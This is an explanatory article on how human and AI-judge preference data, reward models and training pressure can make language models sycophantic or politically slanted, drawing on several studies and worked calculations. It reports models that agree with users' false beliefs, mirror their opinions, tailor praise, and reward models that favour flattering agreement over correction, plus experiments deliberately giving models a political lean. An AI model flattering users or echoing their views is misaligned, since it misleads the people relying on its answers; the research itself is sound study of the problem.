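Preference datasets probably give raters more chances to reward agreement than to reward particular values. In about 60% of the HH-RLHF pairs that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, one response agreed with the user more than the other. Few pairs may have let raters choose between, say, a conservative answer and a liberal one.

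### What the datasets record about raters

The public HH-RLHF data do not link choices to individual raters or their politics, so the analyses can show that raters favoured answers that agreed with the user, but not what the raters' ideology was. If all 115 crowdworkers had been left-leaning, they would probably have written more left-leaning prompts and rewarded more left-leaning answers. The margin for agreement could still have been 10.6%, as it could with an entirely right-leaning workforce.

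Without individual records, researchers also can't tell whether the preference for agreement was widespread among raters. A small group at one stage produced most of Anthropic's data, so a few prolific crowdworkers who strongly preferred agreement could have created much of the effect that Sharma and colleagues found. Sharma and colleagues checked their result by leaving out a sixth of the data, but this would not reveal such an influence because they removed comparisons at random instead of removing all of a given person's comparisons.

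*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) includes much more about its raters. It breaks down its 1,500 participants by standard demographic characteristics, although 104 of them completed only the survey and rated no answers. Sana, Wu and Wells write in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) that public preference datasets rarely contain such detail. They used seven of the characteristics to make PRISM's raters more representative of American adults: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. A group that matches the population on all seven could still lean left or right.

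Community Alignment records which choices came from the same rater and includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries, but Zhang and colleagues did not balance them by politics. Their survey is more relevant, but they inferred people's values from the answers they chose. This shows that choices vary, but showing that attitudes affect them would require a separate measure of attitudes that predicts the choices.

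None of these analyses links a rater's politics to the answers that rater preferred. Demographic characteristics are a poor substitute for political views, since the toxicity studies found that they only weakly predict how an individual will label a text.

Community Alignment's design would suit a direct test of these effects. Its typical rater made 67 comparisons, enough to see whether someone repeatedly favours the same side, while PRISM's typical rater made 19. Its 2,582 shared prompts let researchers compare how different people chose between the same answers. If the raters also completed a short political questionnaire, researchers could test whether political attitudes affect these choices, much as they did with ratings of toxic posts. They could then use shared prompts in which the user takes a political position to see whether raters who disagree with that position still choose the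 answer that supports it.

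## How a tilt in the labels becomes a tilt in the model: calculation and tests on reward models

The preference for agreement in existing datasets is modest, and whether it matters depends on how training uses it. Shapira and colleagues analysed this mathematically for an idealised form of RLHF, with unlimited preference data and training that reaches the exact optimum. They wrote about users with false beliefs, but their formulas also apply to political lean.

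### From choices to scores

Developers commonly train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The formula has the same form as in the earlier regression on 23 features. It can also be used in reverse to calculate the difference between the scores from the raters' choices. If raters choose A with probability *p*, the difference is the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A 70% preference corresponds to a difference of 0.85, and a 54% preference to 0.16. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

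Shapira and colleagues divide the possible answers to a prompt into those that agree with the user's belief and those that correct it. A rater's choice between two agreeing answers helps the reward model rank those two, but only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, can show whether agreement should score higher than correction. For each mixed pair, the researchers calculate the log-odds of a rater choosing the agreeing answer, then average these values. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the reward gap, which is the mean score of agreeing answers minus the mean score of correcting ones.

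### From scores to behaviour

The next stage of training raises the language model's average score, minus a penalty for departing from the base model it started as. Shapira and colleagues use β for the optimisation pressure, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score). If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another, this simplifies to:

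new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

When the base model is split evenly and β is 1, the trained model's answers split in exactly the same proportions as the raters' choices. When β is above 1, the model exaggerates the majority's preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same result and concludes that both RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference data without a separate reward model, vastly over-represent the majority. That paper uses β for the penalty, so a larger β there means less pressure.

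*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that if 51% of raters prefer one answer, a model that maximises reward with no penalty will give only that answer. With a penalty, β must be about 115 for the same majority to push an evenly split model to give that answer 99% of the time. The paper proposes a different training target that makes the model's answers match the split among raters on questions of opinion.

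Optimisation can only change the proportions of answers that the base model already gives. Multiplying the odds of agreement by 2.2 raises the agreement rate from 50% to 69%, but from 1% to only about 2%. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect little amplification where a model is already confident of the same answer whatever the user believes.

### A worked example with liberal and conservative raters

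The figures in this example are invented, and the results are calculated from the formulas above. Raters prefer the answer from their own political side 70% of the time. The base model gives liberal and conservative answers equally often, and answers from the same side all get the same score.

Suppose 60% of the raters are liberal and they judge answers to other people's prompts. They choose the liberal answer in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of comparisons, which makes the reward gap 0.16. At a β of 5, the odds of a liberal answer rise from 1 to e^(5 × 0.16), or about 2.2, so the model gives it 69% of the time. At a β of 10, the figure is 83%. These odds don't depend on who is asking, so the model leans liberal by the same amount for every user.

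Suppose each rater writes a prompt that states an opinion and then judges the answers to it. Also suppose that raters on either side choose the answer that agrees with them 70% of the time. The reward gap in favour of agreement is then 0.85, and at a β of 5 the model mirrors the user's opinion 99% of the time.

| Who rates the answers | Answer with the advantage | Raters choose it | Model gives it, β = 5 | Model gives it, β = 10 |
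|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent raters, 60% liberal | Liberal | 54% | 69% | 83% |
| Independent raters, 50% liberal | Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Authors of opinionated prompts | The one that agrees with the user | 70% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

When raters label answers to prompts they wrote themselves (author-coupled labelling), the model can learn both a fixed lean and mirroring. If raters in a 60% liberal workforce ask plain questions that reveal no opinion, they still choose the liberal answer 54% of the time. The model would then lean liberal on neutral questions and mirror the user's views on questions that reveal them.

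Collecting more comparisons from the same workforce would only make the 54% estimate more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could also tilt raters' judgments in a lasting way.

Amplification is less certain in practice than in the example, because real training stops short of the optimum and answers from the same side differ in quality and therefore in score.

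### Why winning most comparisons may not be enough

When scores vary within a group, agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however often agreement wins, because log-odds have no lower limit, so a few losses by large margins can outweigh many wins by small ones.

In another invented case, nine in ten agreeing answers are reasonable and beat a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is offensive and beats a correction 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, the same share as the liberal answers above. But their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so corrections get the higher reward on average.

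The reversal holds only when β is small. As β increases, the model stops producing the offensive answers and keeps the reasonable ones, which score higher than corrections. In this case, agreement rises above its original level once β passes about 0.1 and reaches 87% at a β of 5. The average gap reliably predicts only the effect of the first small step of training.

Shapira and colleagues describe an opposite case, in which a few corrections are excellent. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 3. A model that starts out agreeing half the time then agrees 55% of the time at a β of 0.5 but only 15% of the time at a β of 2, because stronger pressure concentrates its answers on the excellent corrections. The best answers of each kind, agreeing or correcting, therefore matter more as pressure increases.

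The link between choices and scores can also fail. Shapira and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which raters usually prefer answer D to C and C to B, but nearly always prefer B to D. Giving each answer a single score cannot represent this circle of preferences. In this example, the fitted scores favour correction even though the average log-odds favour agreement.

The researchers prove that even if the reward model fits poorly, agreement still gets the higher average score as long as the tilt is large enough compared with the model's errors. For example, if all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a 54% preference for agreement is guaranteed not to reverse only if the reward model's average error on mixed pairs is below about 1.4 percentage points. For a 70% preference, the limit is about 7.6 points. The reward model's other errors may therefore outweigh small political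 tilts among raters, while a strong tendency to reward agreement is more likely to survive.

### The author-coupling conjecture

Whether raters wrote the prompt themselves should affect self-agreement much more than user-agreement. So Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic models than independent labelling depends on self-agreement being a large part of the problem.

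The difference between using independent raters and having users rate answers to their own prompts should be greatest for unusual beliefs. Suppose a user believes a conspiracy theory that one rater in ten shares, and raters again choose their own side 70% of the time. Independent raters would choose the agreeing answer in 34% of comparisons, and at a β of 5, a model that initially agreed half the time would end up agreeing about 4% of the time. If believers rated the answers to their own prompts, it would agree 99% of the time. Independent raters would do little to correct a misconception that 80% of them share, and the model would still agree 92% of the time.

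No one seems to have tested the conjecture directly. Existing preference datasets differ in too many other ways to allow a fair comparison, and the misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues used only independent raters, so it had no author-coupled group to compare them with.

A proper test would have prompt authors and strangers judge the same answers, and would train a separate reward model on each group's choices. About 90 comparisons per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 70% against 50%. Detecting 55% against 50% would take roughly 1,600, which is still few for a preference dataset. These are minimums because they assume independent comparisons, and training useful reward models would take more.

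### How public reward models score agreement

Shapira and colleagues also measured the reward gap in three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. They took trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions, and added either a user's wrong guess or, after the chatbot's first answer, a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The reward models then scored the answers.

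The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

Correction therefore scored higher on most prompts. The count also includes gaps of any size, so it doesn't show how strongly the reward models favoured agreement on the other prompts. Tone may explain some of the gaps, because a model told to support the user probably sounds more encouraging. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts contained no real error to correct, such as one in which the user asks the chatbot for its favourite colour and guesses blue.

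The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts how sycophancy changes under best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of *N* answers. As *N* increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on prompts where correction had. A different model had written the answers used to measure the gap, so the gap wasn't just a peculiarity of one model's writing. But the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, so the test confirms the amplification step but provides no evidence about the raters whose labels trained the reward model.

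Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores. In the worked example, every liberal answer scores above every conservative one, so the best of four answers is liberal unless all four are conservative. This makes 94% of the selected answers liberal, whether the gap is 0.16 or 0.85. The scores of real liberal and conservative answers overlap, so a small gap has a much weaker effect.

Shapira and colleagues also compared one language model before and after reinforcement learning and found that the later version was more sycophantic. This is consistent with their theory, but it is only one comparison.

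### Mixed results with the reward model for Claude 2

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They had an earlier Claude model write 32 answers to each prompt, then used the reward model to select the best from up to 32 of them. When they selected from more answers, the selected answer was less likely to follow a user's suggestion about a factual question or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

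By contrast, during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated the mistake about the poem more often as training went on. It also tailored its feedback more often, for example by praising an argument more when the user liked it. This tailoring is probably the behaviour closest to political mirroring.

The same reward model thus reduced one kind of sycophancy under best-of-N selection, yet that kind increased during reinforcement learning. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues allows for this. The reward gap is an average over the answers a particular model tends to give, so one reward model can produce opposite gaps for two models that tend to answer differently. The training prompts also differed from the test prompts, so Claude 2 may have learned a behavior on one kind of question and applied it to another.

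Sharma and colleagues also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model without retraining it, by inserting a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. Best-of-N selection with this version consistently produced less sycophantic answers. The original reward model could apparently score truthful answers higher, but did not always do so without the added exchange.

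It showed a similar weakness on the misconceptions that crowdworkers had judged, scoring persuasive agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored agreement, because the corrections had no explanation and the researchers had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 candidates. When the corrections explained the error, the model still scored agreement higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

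In a further test on these hardest misconceptions, the researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic and generated 4,096 answers to each. A judge that always chose a truthful answer when there was one would still have chosen a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. The Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, so it often passed over an available truthful one.

### What happens at each stage of training

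Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy before and after preference training in three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. In the test most relevant to politics, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The table shows how often the model chose the user's side, averaged over questions about politics, philosophy and language-technology research.

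| Model | After pretraining | After imitating example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Most of the mirroring was present before preference training began. Across this test and two others, which covered factual questions and personal advice, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase in the table, for OLMo 3, came from a further training stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

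These results count against the idea that raters' preferences are the main source of sycophancy, but the percentages understate how much preference training can change a model. A model that already sides with the user 85% of the time can rise by at most 15 percentage points. Tülu 3's increase from 84.8% to 92.0% roughly doubles its odds of agreeing, and the same change in odds would take an evenly split model from 50% to about 67%.

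Raters' preferences could also enter a model before preference training. If some of the example answers came from chatbots that had already been through RLHF, a model imitating them would pick up what those chatbots had learned from raters. Developers also sometimes have AI systems make the comparisons, so even an increase during preference training need not come from human raters. Not all models start out agreeable. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not hold for OpenAI's models.

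Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a tilted reward changes a model, because they altered the reward on purpose. They trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose scoring instructions either emphasised or suppressed a value such as empathy or supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, emphasis produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppression. The researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy; with values chosen at random, emphasis increased agreement for some and reduced it for others. The effect is small but supports the link from reward to behaviour, although the experiment can't show that human raters create such rewards.

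### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the reward model scores agreement too highly, developers could lower the score of agreeing answers before training on it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from making a model more sycophantic than its base model. When all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another, the penalty equals the gap between the two scores, which is 0.85 if raters choose agreement 70% of the time. When scores vary within each kind of answer, the penalty also depends on β. If the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero.

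The researchers prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this penalty changes the trained model least. They did not try it in training, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic. The penalty only prevents further increases, so a model like SmolLM3, which sided with the user 92% of the time before preference training, could keep doing so.

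Shapira and colleagues apply the penalty only when the user's belief is false, so a developer using it must know which beliefs are false. The developer can know this for a trivia question but not for an opinion on the minimum wage, where reasonable people disagree.

Applying the penalty to opinions anyway could create a new imbalance. In the worked example with a 60% liberal workforce and independent labelling, agreement rises for liberal users and falls for conservative ones. A penalty set for each prompt would return liberal users to an even split of liberal and conservative answers but leave conservative users with liberal answers 69% of the time. A single penalty based on average agreement across both groups would be zero because the rise and fall cancel out, so the fixed lean would remain.

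The method also needs a program that can detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often only hint at their views, and that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people independently labelled 48 conversations. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue for the chatbot to follow and 0.67 on the final verdict on sycophancy. AI judges do about as well as people. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o matched the majority of three human labellers on 81.5% of 300 responses, and the humans agreed with each other 75.2% of the time.

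That level of accuracy may be enough to measure sycophancy but not to train against it. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 80% of both agreeing and correcting answers, and always misclassifies the same answers. In the author-coupled example, where a β of 5 produced 99% agreement, a penalty of 0.85 with this detector would reduce agreement only to about 95%. The model would shift towards the fifth of agreeing answers that the detector misses, since they keep their full reward.

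## Training experiments that change whose judgments are used

The calculations above assume a tilt among raters. Researchers can test whether real raters' attitudes change a model by training copies of it on different people's feedback and comparing the copies. Agis Lerner and colleagues tried this with fairness classifiers and found that replacing Democrats' labels with Republicans' made almost no difference. Others have tried it with models that write answers.

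### Liberal and conservative feedback

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, including 587 liberals and 208 conservatives. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender. Some prompts were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are stupid. Participants rated each answer on five-point scales for toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness, meaning how well the answer recognised and considered the user's emotions.

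The answers came from an "uncensored" model, one without safety filtering. The researchers told it to write some answers as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy would, and to focus on empathy or equality in others. The raters therefore probably saw more political variety than Zhang and colleagues found in chatbots' ordinary answers.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. They used DPO, with the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. Both groups in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings. Since 208 conservatives rated five answers each, the political comparison could have used at most 1,040 ratings from each group.

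OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware (1) or not (0). The table shows the average differences across the seven models. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no true difference.

| Groups compared | Measure the groups had rated | Difference | *p* | Difference on the other measure |
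|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 | Not significant (*p* = 0.50) |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 | Not significant (*p* = 0.88) |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 | Not significant (*p* = 0.86) |

GPT-4o-mini judged about five more answers in every hundred to be emotionally aware when the model that wrote them was trained on ratings from liberals instead of conservatives. Someone who used both models for an afternoon would probably not notice the difference. But it was more than half as large as the effect of training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness, which raised the score by only 0.083.

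The gap between models trained on women's and men's feedback is about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction in toxicity that came from training on everyone's toxicity ratings. How the researchers combined ratings had a larger effect than the raters' gender. When they replaced the individual ratings of each answer with a majority vote, toxicity fell by 0.158 instead of 0.242. Part of the difference may come from having fewer training examples, since a vote turns several ratings into one.

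Training on ratings of emotional awareness also lowered toxicity, by about 0.15. This side effect seems to have been similar for liberals' and conservatives' ratings. The difference between them was not significant, though that doesn't rule out a small one.

Ali and colleagues measured the models' toxicity and emotional awareness and gave them a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, but they did not measure political opinions. Their study therefore does not show whether training on conservatives' ratings moved a model to the right on abortion or equal pay. The data and code are public, so other researchers could repeat the training and ask the models political questions.

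### Whether the raters' politics caused the difference

Only the feedback varied between two copies of a model, so it must have caused any real difference between them. It is less certain that the raters' politics caused the difference.

In the survey, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 1.27 times those of liberals. Higher ratings alone can't explain the result, because adding the same amount to every rating would not have changed how conservatives ranked the answers, or the training pairs based on those rankings. They must also have ranked the answers differently or less consistently.

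A model learns less from inconsistent ratings. Conservatives agreed with each other somewhat less than liberals did about toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 against 0.39). If the same was true for emotional awareness, that may be why models trained on conservatives' ratings improved less. However, Black raters agreed with each other more than White raters did (0.44 against 0.35), and models trained on Black raters' ratings still scored lower, so inconsistency is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

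Another possibility is that conservatives taught the models their own idea of emotional awareness and GPT-4o-mini did not recognise it. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but they may have used the same standard. Having liberals and conservatives rate the finished models' answers would be more informative.

All seven models learned from the same people, so they aren't independent tests of raters' politics. If these 208 conservatives happened to have unusual tastes, every model could have learned those tastes. Two random groups of liberals would also produce slightly different models, but none of the four training experiments included such a comparison. Ali and colleagues chose measures that these groups had rated differently in the survey, so the gaps are probably larger than they would be on a measure chosen at random.

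### A panel chosen by lottery

A developer could instead try to make the raters representative. Sana and colleagues did this with sortition, the selection by lottery used for citizens' assemblies. They drew panels from the 1,394 people in PRISM who had supplied usable comparisons. Every panel had to roughly match American adults on each of seven characteristics. Within that limit, the lottery gave the person least likely to be picked as high a chance as possible. The largest panel that met the quotas had 145 members.

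For the "Hard Panel", the researchers used the lottery to draw one panel and trained only on its members' choices. For the "Soft Panel", they kept everyone's choices but gave more weight to raters the lottery was more likely to select.

The two methods are closely related. Let *L*ᵢ be the average training loss for rater *i*, a measure of how poorly the model fits that person's choices. Training on one panel minimises the average of *L*ᵢ over its 145 members. If rater *i* has a probability πᵢ of being on the panel, then averaging over every panel the lottery could draw gives:

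expected loss = (π₁*L*₁ + π₂*L*₂ + … + πₙ*L*ₙ) / 145

This is exactly what the Soft Panel minimises, so it represents the average of all possible panels.

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO. They tested the models on 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked five models' answers by how well they followed the principle. It ranked each set five times, with the order shuffled. The table shows the results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters.

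| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average number of the other four models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own representative US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The order was the same for the two smaller models. The fairest test of representativeness is the Soft Panel against unweighted PRISM, since both models learned from the same comparisons. The Soft Panel model won 52.0% of the time, with an error range of 50.6% to 53.4%. This small advantage may not come entirely from demographics, because the Soft Panel also kept people who had made many comparisons from counting for more, and unweighted training did not.

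The Hard Panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time, but probably not only because the panel was representative. If that were the only reason, the Soft Panel model should have done nearly as well, because the Soft Panel represents the average panel. All the models received the same number of training updates, so the Hard Panel model went through its small dataset about 20 times, while the unweighted model went through the full data twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the models for the two small datasets with fewer updates, and the models' ranking did not change, but the Hard Panel model still went through its data about 12 times.

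The lottery may also have picked, by chance, people whose choices suited the test. The researchers trained on only one panel, and none of the five conditions used 145 raters picked without quotas.

The experiment provides little evidence about political lean. The quotas did not include politics, and only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. A British churchgoer can fill an American quota for age and religion without sharing the politics of American churchgoers. The test also measured how well answers followed general principles, which could improve without any change in the model's political lean.

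### Feedback from people who share a political side

In some Reddit forums, most members share a political outlook, and their votes on each other's comments can serve as preference data. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected about 242,000 pairs of comments from 63 political forums, including r/Conservative, for *COMPO*. In each pair, the preferred comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other, despite being posted later.

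The researchers trained one reward model that received the forum's name with each question and another that did not. Naming the forum raised accuracy on the political pairs only slightly, from 63.4% to 64.2%. Much of what the models learned therefore either applied across forums with different politics or could be inferred from the question. A question about how to defeat Democrats, for instance, already suggests the forum's politics. Members of a conservative forum also probably chose mostly between comments by other conservatives, which would hide their preference for their own side.

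The forum still made some difference. Kumar and colleagues trained language models with the forum's name in the prompt, and human judges preferred their answers to those of models trained without it. Naming the wrong forum gave worse results.

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, chose training data for its political slant. They started with posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. They used Llama 3 70B to discard posts that did not express the intended politics and, for each remaining post, to write an instruction that the post could answer. The same model then wrote one answer from the intended side and one from the opposing side. In one right-leaning example about President Biden's policies, the preferred answer described devastating consequences and the rejected answer positive ones.

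The researchers used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on either 2,800 right-leaning preference pairs or 2,300 left-leaning ones. They measured the model's politics by having GPT-4 score its opinions from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right), and by giving it the Political Compass, a questionnaire about economic and social issues. The model moved in the intended direction each time. The GPT-4 scores are a rough measure because they are based on five prompts, two of which are identical in the published list.

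In PoliTune, no human rater chose between the answers, and the preferred one was meant to come from the same side every time. By contrast, in the earlier worked example, a workforce that was 60% liberal chose the liberal answer only 54% of the time. Ordinary preference data also contain many prompts unrelated to politics. PoliTune is therefore evidence that a few thousand comparisons can give a model a slant in either direction, but not that ordinary raters supply one.

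In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models pick up bias from the labels they are trained on. They trained standard reward models on preference labels with a known gender bias, and the models largely reproduced it. A consistent political bias might carry over in the same way, but they did not test one.

### When an AI judge replaces the raters

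A model can also pick up unwanted habits when no human rates its answers. The experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues discussed in the last section supported the link from reward to behaviour. It is also evidence about a source of sycophancy other than human raters, because the reward came from an AI judge that scored answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

The researchers derived 3,602 values from an earlier study of conversations between people and AI. They selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that stressed it and another that stressed its opposite. The request for rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but some of the criteria rewarded it. The rubric for social harmony, for example, gave credit to answers that "avoid contentious corrections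 even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric. For every prompt, the model wrote several answers, the judge scored them, and the training made answers with above-average scores more likely. After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested each copy on messages designed to draw out undeserved agreement. The judge used in training did not grade this test.

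| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Stressed the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Stressed the opposite | 36.93% |

The gap of 2.95 percentage points is between two opposing rubrics. A developer who adds "be supportive" to a judge's instructions would be starting from a neutral rubric, and that change corresponds to an increase of about 2 points. Some values had a larger effect, such as supportiveness, where the gap between the paired rubrics was 5.98 points.

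All 20 values produced a gap in the same direction, and the average gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500. It had not levelled off, so longer training might have widened it further. But the experiment used one small model, trained on values selected for their likely effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on human choices for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether AI judges cause more sycophancy than human raters do.

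Replacing most human raters with an AI judge changes how mistakes spread. If one human rater in five rewards flattery, the other four may outvote that person. But a poorly worded rubric can affect every score an AI judge gives, and asking the same judge five times will mostly repeat the error. Recruiting a politically balanced workforce would not help either, because human raters would do little or none of the scoring.

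An advantage of a rubric is that people can read and change it. Gaebler and colleagues turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria. They selected the 89 relevant to their experiments and used an AI model's rankings of answers to estimate how much weight each should have. The resulting reward included an incentive for sycophancy, even though the rankings followed the constitution. Because the criteria were separate, the researchers could find this incentive and replace it with a penalty. The trained models then responded much less to users' stated opinions, including on topics left out of training.

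The same method can give a model a fixed political lean. Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, then trained three models on the highest-scoring answers. All three moved to the right, even on political topics they had not been trained on. By changing one setting, the researchers could vary the models' lean about as widely as existing models differ. In a company that trains its models this way, a few employees who set the weights could influence the models' political lean more than hundreds of raters could.

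Human raters can still have an indirect effect. An AI judge is often a chatbot that has been through preference training, so it may have learned some of its standards from the people who rated its answers.

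## Opinion surveys given to trained models and reward models

The training experiments started with a group of raters and looked for their influence on a model. Other researchers start with a trained model, give it the kind of survey that pollsters give the public, and see whose answers its own most resemble. Some readers then infer who shaped the model, which is much harder to establish.

### How to measure an opinion profile

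In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew had already asked thousands of Americans these questions and recorded their party, age, religion and other characteristics, so the researchers could calculate how each of 60 groups had answered.

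A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Santurkar and colleagues gave each model a question with lettered answers and recorded its probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and so on. They excluded the option of refusing and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. This gave them a distribution of answers for each model, like the one Pew had for each group.

To compare two distributions, they used the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. It is the smallest amount of movement along the answer scale that turns one distribution into the other. If a question has *N* answers, the furthest anyone can move is *N* − 1 steps, so the researchers defined alignment as:

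alignment = 1 − distance / (*N* − 1)

They then averaged this over all the questions. A score of 1 means that the model and the group answered identically.

Suppose pollsters ask how much a higher minimum wage would help low-paid workers. The percentages below are invented.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| A fair amount | 30% | 15% | 25% | 0% |
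| Not much | 15% | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| Not at all | 5% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| **Alignment with Democrats** | | | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Alignment with Republicans** | | | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Turning Model A's answers into the Democrats' requires moving 20 percentage points from "not at all" to "not much", 30 from "not much" to "a fair amount", and 25 from "a fair amount" to "a great deal". In total, 75 percentage points move one step each, so the distance is 0.75. The maximum distance is 3, so the alignment is 1 − 0.75/3 = 0.75.

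Model B always gives the most popular answer among Democrats, but it matches Democrats no better than Model A, which answers at random, and it matches Republicans worse. A model can therefore end up closer to Democrats than to Republicans without having moved closer to Democrats.

### Profiles before and after human feedback

Santurkar and colleagues found something similar when they surveyed nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, which had only learned to predict text, and five had been trained further with human feedback. The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI tuned with reinforcement learning.

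| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The base model matched liberals and conservatives almost equally well, and moderates slightly better. The tuned model matched liberals best, but it matched every group less well than the base model did. Like Model B, it usually put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. For example, when asked about Joe Biden, it expressed approval about 99% of the time, although real Democrats were more divided. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers had converged on the most common answers among liberals and moderates.

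The base models gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models gave answers closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so human feedback did not always bring this shift. The two companies had published too little about their training for any of these comparisons to be a clean before-and-after test.

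None of the nine models represented the American public well. Even the least typical of the 60 groups matched the public better than any model did. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually improved the match a little, but it didn't remove the differences between groups. The models' leanings also varied by topic, and even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion.

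All nine models were a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. The base models had this weakness even though no rater had judged their answers, so a shortage of such people among the raters cannot fully explain it.

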